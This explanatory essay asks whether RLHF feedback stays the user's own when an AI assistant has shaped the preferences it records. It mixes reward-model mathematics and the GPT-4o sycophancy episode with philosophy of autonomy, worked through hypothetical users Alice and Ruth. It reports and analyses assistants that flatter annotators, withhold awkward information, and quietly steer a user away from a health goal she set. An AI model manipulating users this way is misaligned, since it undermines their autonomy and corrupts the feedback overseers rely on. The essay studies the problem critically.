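# Whether human feedback is autonomous when an AI system has shaped the preferences it records

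## What does human feedback record, and how can an AI system shape it?

Human feedback consists of the ratings, comparisons, corrections and choices people make that developers use to train or adjust AI systems. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for what counts as a good output. For example, most people can say which of two poems they like better, even though no formula scores a poem or a piece of advice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known method, uses such judgements to score a system's outputs and trains the system to produce outputs that score highly. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts RLHF among the important tools for deploying recent machine-learning systems.

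Training on human feedback takes people's preferences as its target, which is a problem when the system also affects those preferences. Someone who uses an assistant every day may come to want different things because of it. Their later feedback can then accurately record preferences that the assistant helped to form. Whether those preferences are still the person's own is a question partly about training methods and partly about autonomy, which philosophers have long written about.

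### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled the method up to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), using Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to pick the better one. About an hour of these judgements was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Contractors could also mark two clips as equally good or impossible to compare, and the researchers left the incomparable pairs out of the data.

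*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to written instructions, producing a family of language models called InstructGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's outputs for each prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an output. Finally, the language model produced new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the version trained by imitation.

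Both teams used a statistical rule that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the reward of answer A and r(B) for the reward of answer B. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A difference of 1 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. Fitting the reward model means searching for the rewards under which the recorded choices are most probable. Only differences matter: adding ten to every reward changes no prediction, so a reward has no meaning apart from the choices it predicts.

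Suppose a man asks an assistant to comment on his drafts. Answer A is warm and plays down the faults, while answer B is blunt and lists them. At the start his reward difference, r(A) − r(B), is −1, so he picks the warm answer with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. After some weeks of use the difference is +1, and the probability is about 0.73. A reward model fitted to the later comparisons will score warm answers higher, and training will produce more of them. If the developer pools equal numbers of comparisons from both periods, the average probability of choosing the warm answer is one half and the fitted difference is zero, which wrongly implies that he was indifferent, when he had a preference in each period.

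Nothing in the comparisons bears on why his ranking flipped. The assistant may have flattered him, or he may have learned that the blunt answers were often mistaken, or he may have changed jobs. Even the strength of a preference is hard to read off. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a common version of the rule that includes a parameter for how reliably a person picks what he prefers. In a two-way choice that parameter multiplies the difference in value, so a stronger preference and a more careful chooser leave the same trace. (More care cannot turn 0.27 into 0.73, though. For that, the order itself has to change.)

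A method can follow such a flip without any account of its cause. *PREFER* (2026), which personalises summaries of reviews, includes a test with a simulated user whose interest shifts steadily from one aspect of the reviews to another. The better of two variants moved its estimate towards the new interest after a lag. The experimenters wrote this shift into the simulation, but if the summaries had caused it, the method would have received the same kind of signal and adjusted in the same kind of way.

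### What can change behind a rating

The man's choices could have flipped because of a change in what he believes, what he reports, what he does or what he wants.

When a user who used to prefer blunt answers about his writing starts choosing warm ones, his beliefs may have changed. He still wants to write better, but he may have discovered that the blunt answers were wrong about half the time, and he now thinks the warm ones will help him more. His reports can also change while everything else stays the same, as when a person who has grown friendly towards an assistant clicks the thumbs-up out of courtesy. Behaviour can change on its own too. In a busy month he chooses whichever answer is quicker to read, though he would say, if asked, that the other was better. Or his wants may have changed, so that he used to want to know what was wrong with a draft and now wants to feel good about it.

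Economists call two of these sources of evidence stated preferences, which people report when asked to compare options, and revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. Neither is the same as what a person wants. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert cites the economist Amartya Sen for the point that choice and preference differ. His textbook chapter *The Nature of Preferences* adds that a reward model at best compresses many influences on a judgement into one number, and that reinforcement learning assumes stable rewards while human preferences constantly drift.

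Preference shaping is any change in what a person wants or values that an AI system causes, whether or not anyone intended it. A new belief often leads to a new want, because people want things as means to other things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish these cases from genuine changes of value. If a person has only learned something, a developer could in principle aim at what that person would prefer with better information. But if the person's values have changed, the later preference may be no better informed than the earlier one, and more information will not settle which of the two the system should serve.

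A developer cannot distinguish these cases using comparisons alone. They would have to ask the man what he now believes about the two kinds of answer, see which kind he chooses when a draft matters, or compare him with similar people who never used the assistant.

### Annotators and long-term users

How much an AI system can shape feedback depends on who gives it. A paid annotator usually judges an output once, under written instructions. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to infer what each prompt's writer had intended, and acknowledged that the contractors might guess wrong because they had not written the prompts themselves. They also said that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own labellers and researchers.

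Annotators can also be influenced. Lambert notes that their preferences can shift as they label many examples in a row. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that training may push a model to win annotators over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward information. But an answer to a stranger's question has only a few minutes to influence an annotator, and it seldom concerns the annotator's own life.

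Some users talk to an assistant for months. They bring it their own problems, act on what it tells them and come back, sometimes to a system that remembers earlier conversations. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, see this as a reason to prefer users to annotators. They argue that annotators give opinions in unnatural settings, whereas conversations reveal the authentic long-term goals of real people. They analysed WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT, and found that in 26.5% of user messages, the user tried a request again and gave some feedback on the previous answer. After the fifth turn the share was 83%. They had a language model summarise each user's preferences from that user's history, and they used this summary, or "persona", to decide which answers the user would like.

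This kind of feedback is authentic in that it comes from the person who asked and who will live with the answer, but the assistant may still have shaped her preferences. Jin and colleagues see an advantage in conversations capturing preferences that "adapt over time", because this keeps the training signal current. For the same reason, the signal can also record the assistant's influence on those preferences. WildChat provides little evidence about months of use, because its conversations average only two and a half turns.

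Later methods go further in learning from users' ordinary replies. *UPSHIFT* (2026) is based on the hypothesis that people's follow-up messages are, on average, attempts to get an answer they will like better. It allows that a user's goals may change, and looks for a stable component that remains when many messages are combined. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a small language model learned from the replies of a simulated user who liked concise, casual answers. Its answers beat the original model's in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions, and in more than 95% after 200. A model that adapts this fast to a fixed taste could presumably also keep up with a changing one. The test could not show whether the model had changed the user's taste, because that taste was fixed in advance.

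### How one model's users can train the next

A model's influence on its users becomes a training problem when the developer trains on their feedback. For example, a company might release a model that people use for half a year, and some of them might come to prefer the kind of answer it tends to give. If the company logs their ratings and choices, fits a reward model to this data and uses it to train a successor, the successor starts out favouring answers that people came to like by using the first model.

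Parts of this loop are common practice. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, another chapter of the textbook, that developers want comparisons between outputs from the same family of models as the one in training. Many applications now show users two answers side by side, or thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Companies train on the results from some applications and use the results from others only to compare models. Outsiders can rarely tell which, because few developers disclose how they collect such data. Lambert adds that professional workforces still produce the datasets for the most popular language models, so the loop may be weaker than the number of users suggests.

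This influence can also pass from one company's model to another's. The WildChat users were talking to ChatGPT. Jin and colleagues kept their messages, had a Llama model from Meta rewrite the assistant's side of the conversations, and trained Llama on the result. Any effect ChatGPT had on those users' tastes therefore entered Llama's training data through their messages.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The new version validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI launched it partly because the small group who tried it before release seemed to like it, then began withdrawing it within days. In an earlier statement,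 reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves. The episode is good evidence that training on user approval can reward flattery, but weak evidence that ChatGPT shaped users' preferences, since they may have enjoyed agreeable answers all along.

### Alice and her assistant

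Carroll and colleagues, who build a formal model of changing preferences, open with a case that separates the issues more clearly. Alice has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The developer has trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to keep to good habits. It therefore soothes her worries, and Alice gradually stops being concerned, goes back to fast food with the assistant's support, and ends up satisfied. She approves of how the assistant has treated her, but she would have been horrified by it when she made her original request.

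If someone asks Alice at the end to rate the assistant, she sincerely gives it top marks, and her rating matches what she now does and wants. The story leaves open how the assistant soothed her. The assistant may have told her truthfully that her risks were smaller than she feared, or it may have changed the subject whenever she sounded worried.

Coercion is getting someone to choose something by force or threat, and nobody coerced Alice. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, often without the person noticing. Philosophers dispute its exact definition, and Alice's case may or may not qualify, depending on how the soothing worked. Autonomy is self-government, which here means that a person's preferences and choices are her own in the sense that gives them authority. Alice's final rating is sincere and uncoerced, but it is a further question whether it is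 hers in that sense, and so whether her developer may treat it as showing that the assistant did well.

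## Is it enough that people would endorse their preferences on reflection?

Alice's top marks for her assistant were sincere. One test of whether the preference behind them is also her own is whether she would stand by it after thinking it over. Procedural accounts of autonomy develop this idea. On these accounts, autonomy depends on how a person formed or endorsed a preference, not on what she prefers, so a glutton and an ascetic can both be autonomous. Substantive theories give up that neutrality, because on them autonomy also depends on what she prefers or on her circumstances. A procedural account is structural if only her state of mind when she acts matters, and historical if it also matters how she came to be in that state.

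Two versions of Alice's story help distinguish these accounts. In the first, the assistant persuades her. It explains that diet is likely to affect her condition less than she had feared, gives its sources and asks what she thinks of them. She checks the figures with her doctor and decides that fast food is worth the remaining risk. In the second, the assistant wears her down. Whenever she mentions her health, it says something kind and changes the subject. No single reply is false or out of place, and she never notices the pattern. After five months she has stopped mentioning her health. In both versions, Alice now eats the same meals, feels equally at ease about them and gives the assistant the same rating.

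### Wanting a desire to win

Harry Frankfurt set out the best-known structural account in his 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (reprinted in Watson 1982, *Free Will*, with a critical essay by Watson). Frankfurt was writing about free will, and later philosophers applied his account to autonomy. He starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as eat a burger. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them, but doesn't want to act on it. Unlike the doctor, a person with a second-order *volition* wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act.

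Frankfurt illustrates the difference this makes with three addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants the drug, also wants to abstain, and wants the desire to abstain to win. When the craving wins, it moves him against his will. The wanton, as Frankfurt calls him, may have the same two desires but does not care which wins. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. Frankfurt holds that the willing addict takes the drug freely, although he could not have resisted it. On this view, a person acts freely on a desire if she wants that desire to move her and it does so at least partly because she wants it to. To have a free *will*, she must also be able to make a different desire move her instead.

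When Alice asked the assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, she was in much the same position as the unwilling addict. She expected the appetite to return and wanted not to act on it. The persuaded Alice has since changed her mind about which desire she wants to act on, so she meets Frankfurt's condition. The soothed Alice may meet it too, if she is glad to have become someone who eats without fretting. But she may simply have stopped caring which desire she acts on, and then she acts wantonly where food is concerned, as Frankfurt thinks adults sometimes do. Five months of changing the subject could have had either effect. To find out which, a developer would have to ask her which desire she wants to act on, because a thumbs-up doesn't record that. Even then, if she endorses her appetite, Frankfurt's condition would not distinguish her from the persuaded Alice.

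### Adding the history of the preference

Most people will want to treat the two stories differently, and many philosophers share the underlying intuition. According to Weimer's *Autonomy and History* (2014), theorists commonly hold that a desire is autonomous only if it has the right sort of history, though they disagree about what sort that is.

Gerald Dworkin developed a hierarchy like Frankfurt's in the 1970s, but added a requirement of procedural independence. In *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), Dworkin holds that a person is autonomous only if he identifies with the influences that motivate him and this identification meets certain procedural constraints. In a 1976 formulation, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, a person who identifies with his motives still lacks autonomy if others have influenced him so decisively that we are "not prepared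 to think of it as his own choice".

The persuaded Alice passes, since the assistant gave her material to judge with and left the judging to her. The soothed Alice identifies with her appetite, but her independence is in doubt. The 1976 wording does not help much, because it relies on whether we should think of the choice as hers, which is what we wanted to know. Dworkin's condition needs a separate account of which influences undermine independence, and a reason for including or excluding months of well-timed kindness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Personal Autonomy* (2002) makes the same complaint about any theory that merely stipulates that certain influences "pervert" a person's reasoning. By 1988, Dworkin no longer required a person to actually identify with her preferences. It was enough that she could change them on reflection and make the changed ones effective. The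 soothed Alice's autonomy would then depend on whether she could go back to worrying about her diet if she saw reason to.

John Christman turned the idea of a proper history into a test. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, starts from the observation that nobody is self-made, so that a theory of autonomy has to sort influences rather than exclude them. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions under which, on Christman's account, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire. In paraphrase they are:

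1. She did not resist the development of the desire while she was attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended.
2. Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Minimal rationality is a low bar. Christman requires that a person's beliefs contain no obvious contradictions and that her preferences be transitive, meaning that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C.

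The persuaded Alice passes the test because she watched her mind change and did not object. The soothed Alice was not paying attention, so whether she passes depends on what she would have done if she had been. If someone had shown her the conversations side by side in the third week, she would probably have protested, because she had asked for the opposite treatment. By the fifth month, she might only have shrugged at the same transcript. Christman's wording concerns resistance to the *development* of the desire, which favours the earlier date, and on that reading her preference fails. To apply the test, a developer would have to know how she would have responded, early on, to an accurate description of what the assistant was doing.

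It is hard to know what someone would endorse on reflection. Christman later conceded that hypothetical tests are "notoriously problematic", because accidental features of the imagined situation can affect the result. In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) adds that someone may value a trait but hate how she got it, as a person may love being able to play the piano but detest her teacher's methods. Alice might likewise be glad to be rid of her worries but furious about how she lost them, and it is unclear what result the test should then give.

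Under this test, a lot also depends on the person's own attitude to the process. Christman argues that for any way of forming choices that seems to subvert autonomy, he can describe someone who would autonomously want her choices formed that way. For example, an Alice who knows that brooding over food makes her ill might ask the assistant to steer her off the subject. She might receive exactly the same replies as the soothed Alice, yet her later ease would be her own. Whether the influence was acceptable therefore depends as much on her original request as on the replies.

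Alfred Mele noticed that Christman's rationality condition covered only past reflection, so someone could meet it by forming a desire sensibly, even if they had since lost the power to reconsider it. According to Mele, Christman replied in correspondence that he wanted the condition to require rationality in the present as well. On Mele's own view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, an autonomous agent must be able to reflect critically on her desires and change them in the light of that reflection.

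Mele also excludes certain histories, because of a much-discussed example that Cyr (2018) retells in *Carving a Life from Legacy*. Beth was a petty and rather cruel teenager who became kind through years of effort. Chuck worked just as hard to rid himself of the guilt he felt about torturing animals. One night, while Beth sleeps, a team of psychologists replaces her values with Chuck's but leaves her memories intact. She wakes with a desire to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but on reflection she finds that it fits her values perfectly. She endorses it without reservation and kills him. Beth meets Frankfurt's condition, yet many people judge that she did not act freely. Mele concludes that freedom requires the absence of a history like hers. Philosophers who develop this idea often say that a desire is not a person's own if it came about in a way that bypassed her capacities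 for controlling her mental life.

The assistant changed the persuaded Alice's preferences by engaging those capacities. The soothed Alice is a borderline case. She read every message and could have stopped to think on any evening, but the assistant steered her away from the subject whenever she had reason to think about it. Whether the assistant bypassed her judgement or only failed to prompt it depends on how the change came about, though evidence about what she can still do would also help. If her doctor shows her a bad test result and she reconsiders, she has kept the capacity that Mele requires, whether or not the assistant bypassed her judgement earlier.

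### The regress

Gary Watson's 1975 essay "Free Agency" contains the standard objection to hierarchies. A second-order volition is itself a desire. If Alice's appetite counts as hers only if a higher desire backs it, it is unclear why the higher desire should count as hers without backing. Watson points out that adding higher-order desires to a conflict only adds contenders, and that a person might be a wanton about her second-order desires as well. One could then demand a third-order desire, a fourth, and so on without end.

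Frankfurt had anticipated this objection. He wrote that when a person identifies "decisively" with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. In his example, a man who wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work can properly decline to answer whether he wants to want that. Watson found this either arbitrary or an admission that the explanation depends on commitment rather than the hierarchy. He located a person's standpoint in her values, meaning the ends and principles that she would, in a cool and honest moment, say make up a good life. He thought people deciding what to do mostly ask which course of action is worth taking and seldom ask which of their desires they should act on.

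In 1987, Frankfurt tried again to end the regress. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, he now called a commitment decisive when a person makes it without reservation and sees no reason to keep deliberating. Stopping there is hardly arbitrary, even if she turns out to be mistaken. Later he appealed to a person's *satisfaction* with her motives, meaning an absence of restlessness or resistance. This does end the regress, because an absence of unease is not another desire that needs endorsing.

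Frankfurt's way of ending the regress is awkward in Alice's case. He treats the absence of restlessness and resistance as the mark of a settled will, and an assistant that calms Alice whenever she grows uneasy produces that absence. She would fail his condition in the second month, while still unsettled, and pass it in the fifth, even though the only thing that happened in between was more soothing.

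### When the same influence shapes the reflection

The regress is a problem for the hierarchical theory even if nobody influences anybody. A harder objection is that manipulation or oppression may taint a person's reflective judgements as much as the desires she uses them to test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) points out. Watson asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people to like their place in it, might not have effective second-order volitions. He adds in a note that the difficulty applies equally to his own account, since conditioning could also give people their values.

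Suppose that, besides distracting Alice, the assistant told her on many evenings that worrying about food was a way of punishing herself, and that people who respect themselves learn to let such worries go. She came to believe this. When she later asks herself whether she wants her appetite to move her, she relies on these ideas, which count against the worry. Her endorsement is real, but it has the same source as the preference it is supposed to check, so it adds little evidence that the preference is hers.

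Adding more levels of desire does not help if the assistant's influence reaches all of them. Requiring desires to be coherent, instead of ranking them in levels, does not help either. Marilyn Friedman proposed that a person becomes autonomous by integrating her desires, standards and principles with one another, with no level having authority over the others. Christman objects that conditioning can produce a coherent set of desires just as well, and that even an entire life can be "coherently" manipulated.

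Historical theorists reply that the reflection itself must be free of distorting factors or have an adequate causal history of its own. This deals with the regress, because whether Alice's reflection was distorted does not depend on her approval. Whether it deals with shaped reflection is less clear. Christman raises a hard case in a note about Robert Young, who held that a desire is autonomous if a person still identifies with it after learning where it came from. Christman answers that conditioning may be so fierce that a person would identify with the desire despite knowing its origin.

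Christman's conditions were meant to exclude such people, but Alice satisfies those conditions in the fifth month. Nothing inhibits her reflection, and she reflects often and fluently, using ideas that the assistant gave her. Her beliefs contain no obvious contradictions, since thorough influence tends to remove those, and she is not deceiving herself if she believes what she has heard many times from a source she trusts. To deny that she is autonomous, one would have to say that the standards she uses to reflect on her desires are themselves distorted, and that requires a test for standards. The test can't reject every standard that came from someone else, because parents, teachers and friends also give people the standards by which they later judge their own desires, and nobody thinks that this always robs them of autonomy.

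A stricter test would require a person to reflect with accurate information and good reasons. Christman rejects this because an external standard would separate autonomy from the judgements that real people make, and so from self-government. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he also raises the practical difficulty that most citizens do not reach the self-knowledge and reflective endorsement that political legitimacy seems to demand. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* argues that minimal standards of reflection face fatal counterexamples, while richer ones exclude people whom we take to be autonomous. It concludes that no procedure of rational reflection confers autonomy, which depends instead on whether a person's actions flow from her substantive commitments. That avoids the puzzle about reflection, but an assistant that can change a person's standards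 can presumably change her commitments too.

Alice's case is easier to resolve than this suggests, because she formed her standards before she met the assistant. We can use them to distinguish the two versions of the story if we apply them to how her preference changed, not just to the result. If someone had told the earlier Alice only that she would end up eating fast food contentedly, she would have been horrified in both versions. If they had also told her how it would happen, she might well have accepted being convinced by evidence she could check, but she would surely have rejected being distracted until she forgot.

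The earlier standards could be worse than the later ones. A woman whose mother taught her to despise her own body might be right to abandon the standards she started with, even if an assistant talked her out of them. And a person who has talked to assistants since childhood may have no standards that assistants did not help to form. The historical reply therefore works best when the influence has a definite beginning and there is a record of what the person thought before it. Without such a beginning, a theorist still has to say which influences on a person's standards are acceptable.

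### A fully remade Alice

Suppose the assistant has influenced everything in Alice that bears on the matter: her appetite, her wish to be moved by it, and the standards by which she approves of that wish. Another woman has reached the same state of mind, in every relevant respect, through years of her own reflection. A purely structural theory makes autonomy depend only on a person's present state of mind, so if the other woman is autonomous, Alice is too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a strict account of this kind treats both the origin and the content of a person's higher-order attitudes as irrelevant to whether she governs herself.

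Frankfurt accepted the consequence from the beginning. In a note to the 1971 essay, he imagines that someone else has deliberately turned a man into a willing addict. He thinks both may be fully responsible when the man takes the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches for the same lamp at the same moment are each fully responsible for turning it on.

Cyr defends this position using Greg Egan's short story "Reasons to Be Cheerful". Mark, the narrator, has lost the ability to feel pleasure after treatment for a brain tumour. A surgeon gives him a neural prosthesis modelled on the brains of 4,000 dead men. At first it makes him enjoy nearly everything. The surgeon then gives him software to adjust his own tastes, and he uses it to fall in love with Julia, a customer in the bookshop where he works. At times he suspects that he did not really choose her. By the end he decides that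 he is not very different from anyone else, since everybody has to make a life out of what ancestors, upbringing and chance have put into them.

Cyr argues from this that if people can become free at all, a person can act freely from a character she did not control. Every person began to exist, and when she first acted as an agent, she had no control over the character she acted from. The same is true of the remade Alice, and of Beth on the morning after the operation. A theory that denies them freedom because they did not control what made them risks denying it to everyone.

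The argument works against anyone who thinks autonomy requires having made oneself, but it is less effective against Mele and Christman, who don't think that. A small child has no settled values for her parents to override, whereas Beth had values she had worked for and Alice had a plan she had asked the assistant to protect. One can accept that nobody chooses the character they start with and still object when someone bypasses the capacities a person has since acquired. Structural theorists have a stronger case about what follows once the change is complete. The remade Alice reasons, plans and answers for what she does, so it would be strange to treat her wishes as nobody's. But in Frankfurt's example of the two switches, the other party is fully responsible too. Even if the preference is now hers, it came from the assistant's influence, and her approval of it is poor evidence that the influence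 did her any good.

### What the feedback would have to contain

Applying any of the procedural accounts requires more than a record of which answer someone chose, and how much more depends on the account.

| Account | What the record would need besides the rating | What to look for in Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Which desire the person wants to act on, asked at the time of the rating | Whether she is glad that her appetite moves her, or no longer cares |
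| Dworkin | The influences behind her endorsement, and whether she can still alter the preference | How often the assistant steered her off the subject of her health |
| Christman | Her response to an accurate account of how the preference developed, preferably from before the change was complete | What she would have said in the third week on seeing the pattern |
| Mele | Evidence that she can revise the preference, and that nothing bypassed her capacities in producing it | What she does when her doctor gives her bad news |

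A question added to the rating form could check only Frankfurt's condition, because Dworkin's, Christman's and Mele's conditions depend on how the user's preferences were formed. Prompting users to reflect before they rate would produce the same kind of information, and would be open to the objection that the assistant may have shaped the reflection as well.

Conversation logs already contain some of this information. They record what the assistant said and in what order, and they may include an early statement of what the user wanted, such as Alice's request that the assistant refuse her. They do not show what she noticed, what she heard from other people, or how she would have reacted to a description of the pattern while it was forming. A developer can learn how she would have reacted only by describing the pattern to her at the time, because by the fifth month she no longer holds the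 views that would have led her to object.

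## Do a person's circumstances and the content of the preference matter too?

If a developer collected everything that the procedural accounts require, it might find that some users understood exactly how the assistant was influencing them and approved. Under those accounts, these users' preferences would count as their own, even if they wanted to have no say. Many feminist philosophers reject that result, and one of the examples they discuss most is a wife.

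### The deferential wife

Thomas Hill described a deferential wife in 1973. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to see and moves to a new city for his job, because she considers her own friendships less important. He does not defer to her in return. She seldom forms interests or ideals of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. She is also quite content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Andrea Westlund thinks the wife passes Frankfurt's test, since the wife seems to identify wholeheartedly with her wish to defer.

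Paul Benson makes a similar complaint about Christman's historical test. He imagines an eighteen-year-old student who does well at college and has many friends, but feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair and make-up. She has absorbed the norms of beauty so deeply that she would probably not have resisted them even if she had noticed herself absorbing them.

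Philosophers who think that these women lack autonomy must add to the procedural conditions. Weak substantive theories require a certain attitude towards oneself, such as self-respect, but don't restrict what a person may prefer. Strong substantive theories treat certain preferences or situations as incompatible with autonomy. Many of these theories are called theories of *relational autonomy*, a broad feminist project of describing self-government for people who were formed by others and still depend on them. Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that relationships can help or hinder autonomy. They disagree about whether certain social conditions are part of what autonomy *is*, which would mean that two people with identical minds could differ in how autonomous they are.

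### A user who wants to be told what to do

A user of an AI assistant could resemble the deferential wife. Ruth, for example, runs a small guest house. Two years ago she began asking an assistant what to charge for rooms, and she now asks it about most things, including which guests to turn away and how to answer her brother's letters. She rates answers low when they lay out options and high when they tell her what to do.

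Nobody hid any of this from Ruth. After three months her daughter went through the conversations with her, and Ruth recognised the pattern and was pleased with it. She sometimes feels an urge to decide for herself, but she wants her wish for guidance to win. She can still reconsider, as she did when several guests complained about a price. Frankfurt, Dworkin, Christman and Mele would probably all have to accept that her preference is her own.

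But Ruth has also come to think that her own opinion is worth little. She believes that a woman who left school at sixteen shouldn't make decisions about money. The assistant now runs her bookings and accounts, the company behind it can change the terms whenever it likes, and the nearest bookkeeper is an hour's drive away.

### Does she still trust her own judgement?

In Benson's best-known case, a woman is excitable, imaginative and prone to outbursts in public. Her husband, a physician whom she trusts, treats her temperament as a symptom of instability. She becomes helpless and disoriented and loses her sense of her own worth. She doesn't resist the change, because the reasons for it come from a medical establishment that she and everyone around her respect. Benson holds that she can still reason perfectly well but is no longer autonomous. To be autonomous, she would have to regard herself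 as "competent to answer for [her] conduct" by the standards she thinks others could fairly apply to her.

The corresponding question for an assistant's user is whether she still trusts her own judgement, and Ruth doesn't. An assistant might undermine that trust without belittling her, just by being right more often than she is and sounding sure of itself when it isn't.

Sometimes, though, the assistant does know better. Carolyn McLeod, who also thinks that autonomy requires self-trust, adds that the trust has to be justified, so a person can go wrong by overestimating her competence as well as by underestimating it. A user who leaves her tax return to an assistant because she gets the sums wrong is judging herself correctly. Ruth may be right to doubt her arithmetic, but she has much less reason to doubt her judgement about her brother, whom she has known for fifty years and whom the assistant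 knows only from what she has typed. To apply this condition, a developer would have to ask users how much they trust their own judgement on each subject, and compare their answers with how good that judgement is.

### Can she give reasons that are not the assistant's?

Westlund's own theory is that a person governs herself if she is disposed to hold herself answerable to other people's criticism of the commitments that guide her actions. Westlund imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate place. One is prepared to listen to critics and respond, even if they never convince her, and the other isn't. On this theory, only the first is autonomous. Westlund calls her theory formal because it does not restrict what a person may be committed to. Benson doubts that it can stay neutral, since anyone who holds herself answerable is already applying some normative expectation to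 herself.

The deferential wife would almost certainly fail. If she answers a critic at all, her answers depend on her husband's reasons. Suppose Ruth's brother asks why she won't sell him the field behind the guest house, and she reads out the assistant's explanation. He objects that it leaves out the access road, so she types in his objection and reads out the reply. Her brother is arguing with the assistant, and Ruth is only relaying what each of them says.

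Westlund's condition requires that a user can respond to an objection herself. Also requiring that her reasons never came from an assistant would be too strict. The persuaded Alice got her reasons from her assistant, but she checked them with her doctor and could have defended her decision to a friend. To find out whether a user can respond to objections herself, someone would have to question her when the assistant isn't there.

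The condition may also be too easy to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that people who have embraced an oppressive norm are often confident enough to argue for it. Benson's student, for example, could articulately explain why a woman ought to put effort into her appearance.

### Could she recognise a false norm?

Natalie Stoljar responds by looking at the norm itself. Her essay "Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition" (2000) defends the intuition that preferences shaped by oppressive norms of femininity are not autonomous. She explains this using normative competence, the ability to recognise the standards that apply to one's conduct and to judge by them. Susan Wolf had illustrated the lack of it with JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant, who grows up sharing his father's values and so cannot tell right from wrong. On Stoljar's account, the student has absorbed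 the false norm that her worth depends on her appearance, and so has similarly lost the ability to see that it is false.

Ruth's belief about women who left school at sixteen could be a norm of this kind. Her daughter might show her that the guest house was full in most of the years when Ruth set the prices herself. Ruth still has the ability Stoljar cares about if she can take that in, but she has lost it if she dismisses the evidence as luck and would dismiss any other.

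On some strong theories, the content of the preference is enough to make it non-autonomous. Hill thinks the deferential wife fails to treat herself as a moral equal. Susan Babbitt thinks she mistakes her objective interests, and that she would go on choosing deference even with full information and a vivid imagination, because servility has become part of who she is. On theories like these, a preference for subservience is not autonomous, whatever the evidence about Ruth's self-trust or history. But a rule that covered every preference for being told what to do would include a driver who lets a navigation app choose the route, so it would have to be limited to the important parts of a person's life.

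Critics object that these theories confuse governing oneself with governing oneself *well*. The theories also require someone to decide which norms are false. Ruth's belief is one of the easier cases to judge, because part of it is a factual claim about her ability. But an assistant's users disagree about religion, marriage and duties to parents. A developer that discounted the ratings of users whose views it judged false would be imposing the company's own views.

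### Are there real alternatives, and can she leave?

Joseph Raz argues that a person needs an adequate range of options to be autonomous. He imagines a woman alone on a desert island with a wild animal that constantly hunts her. She may be entirely rational, but her options are too limited for her to be capable of autonomy. Raz thinks the options also have to matter, and he gives the example of a man trapped in a pit with enough food to live on, who can decide little more than whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his ear. Marilyn Friedman, quoted in Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), similarly asks for "a significant array of opportunities" to act on what deeply matters to the person.

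When an app has Ruth pick the better of two answers from the same model, she has a choice, but it may be like the choices in the pit. Both answers are to raise the price, and one is just worded more politely. Whether she has real alternatives depends on what she could do without the assistant, which is not much when the nearest bookkeeper is an hour away.

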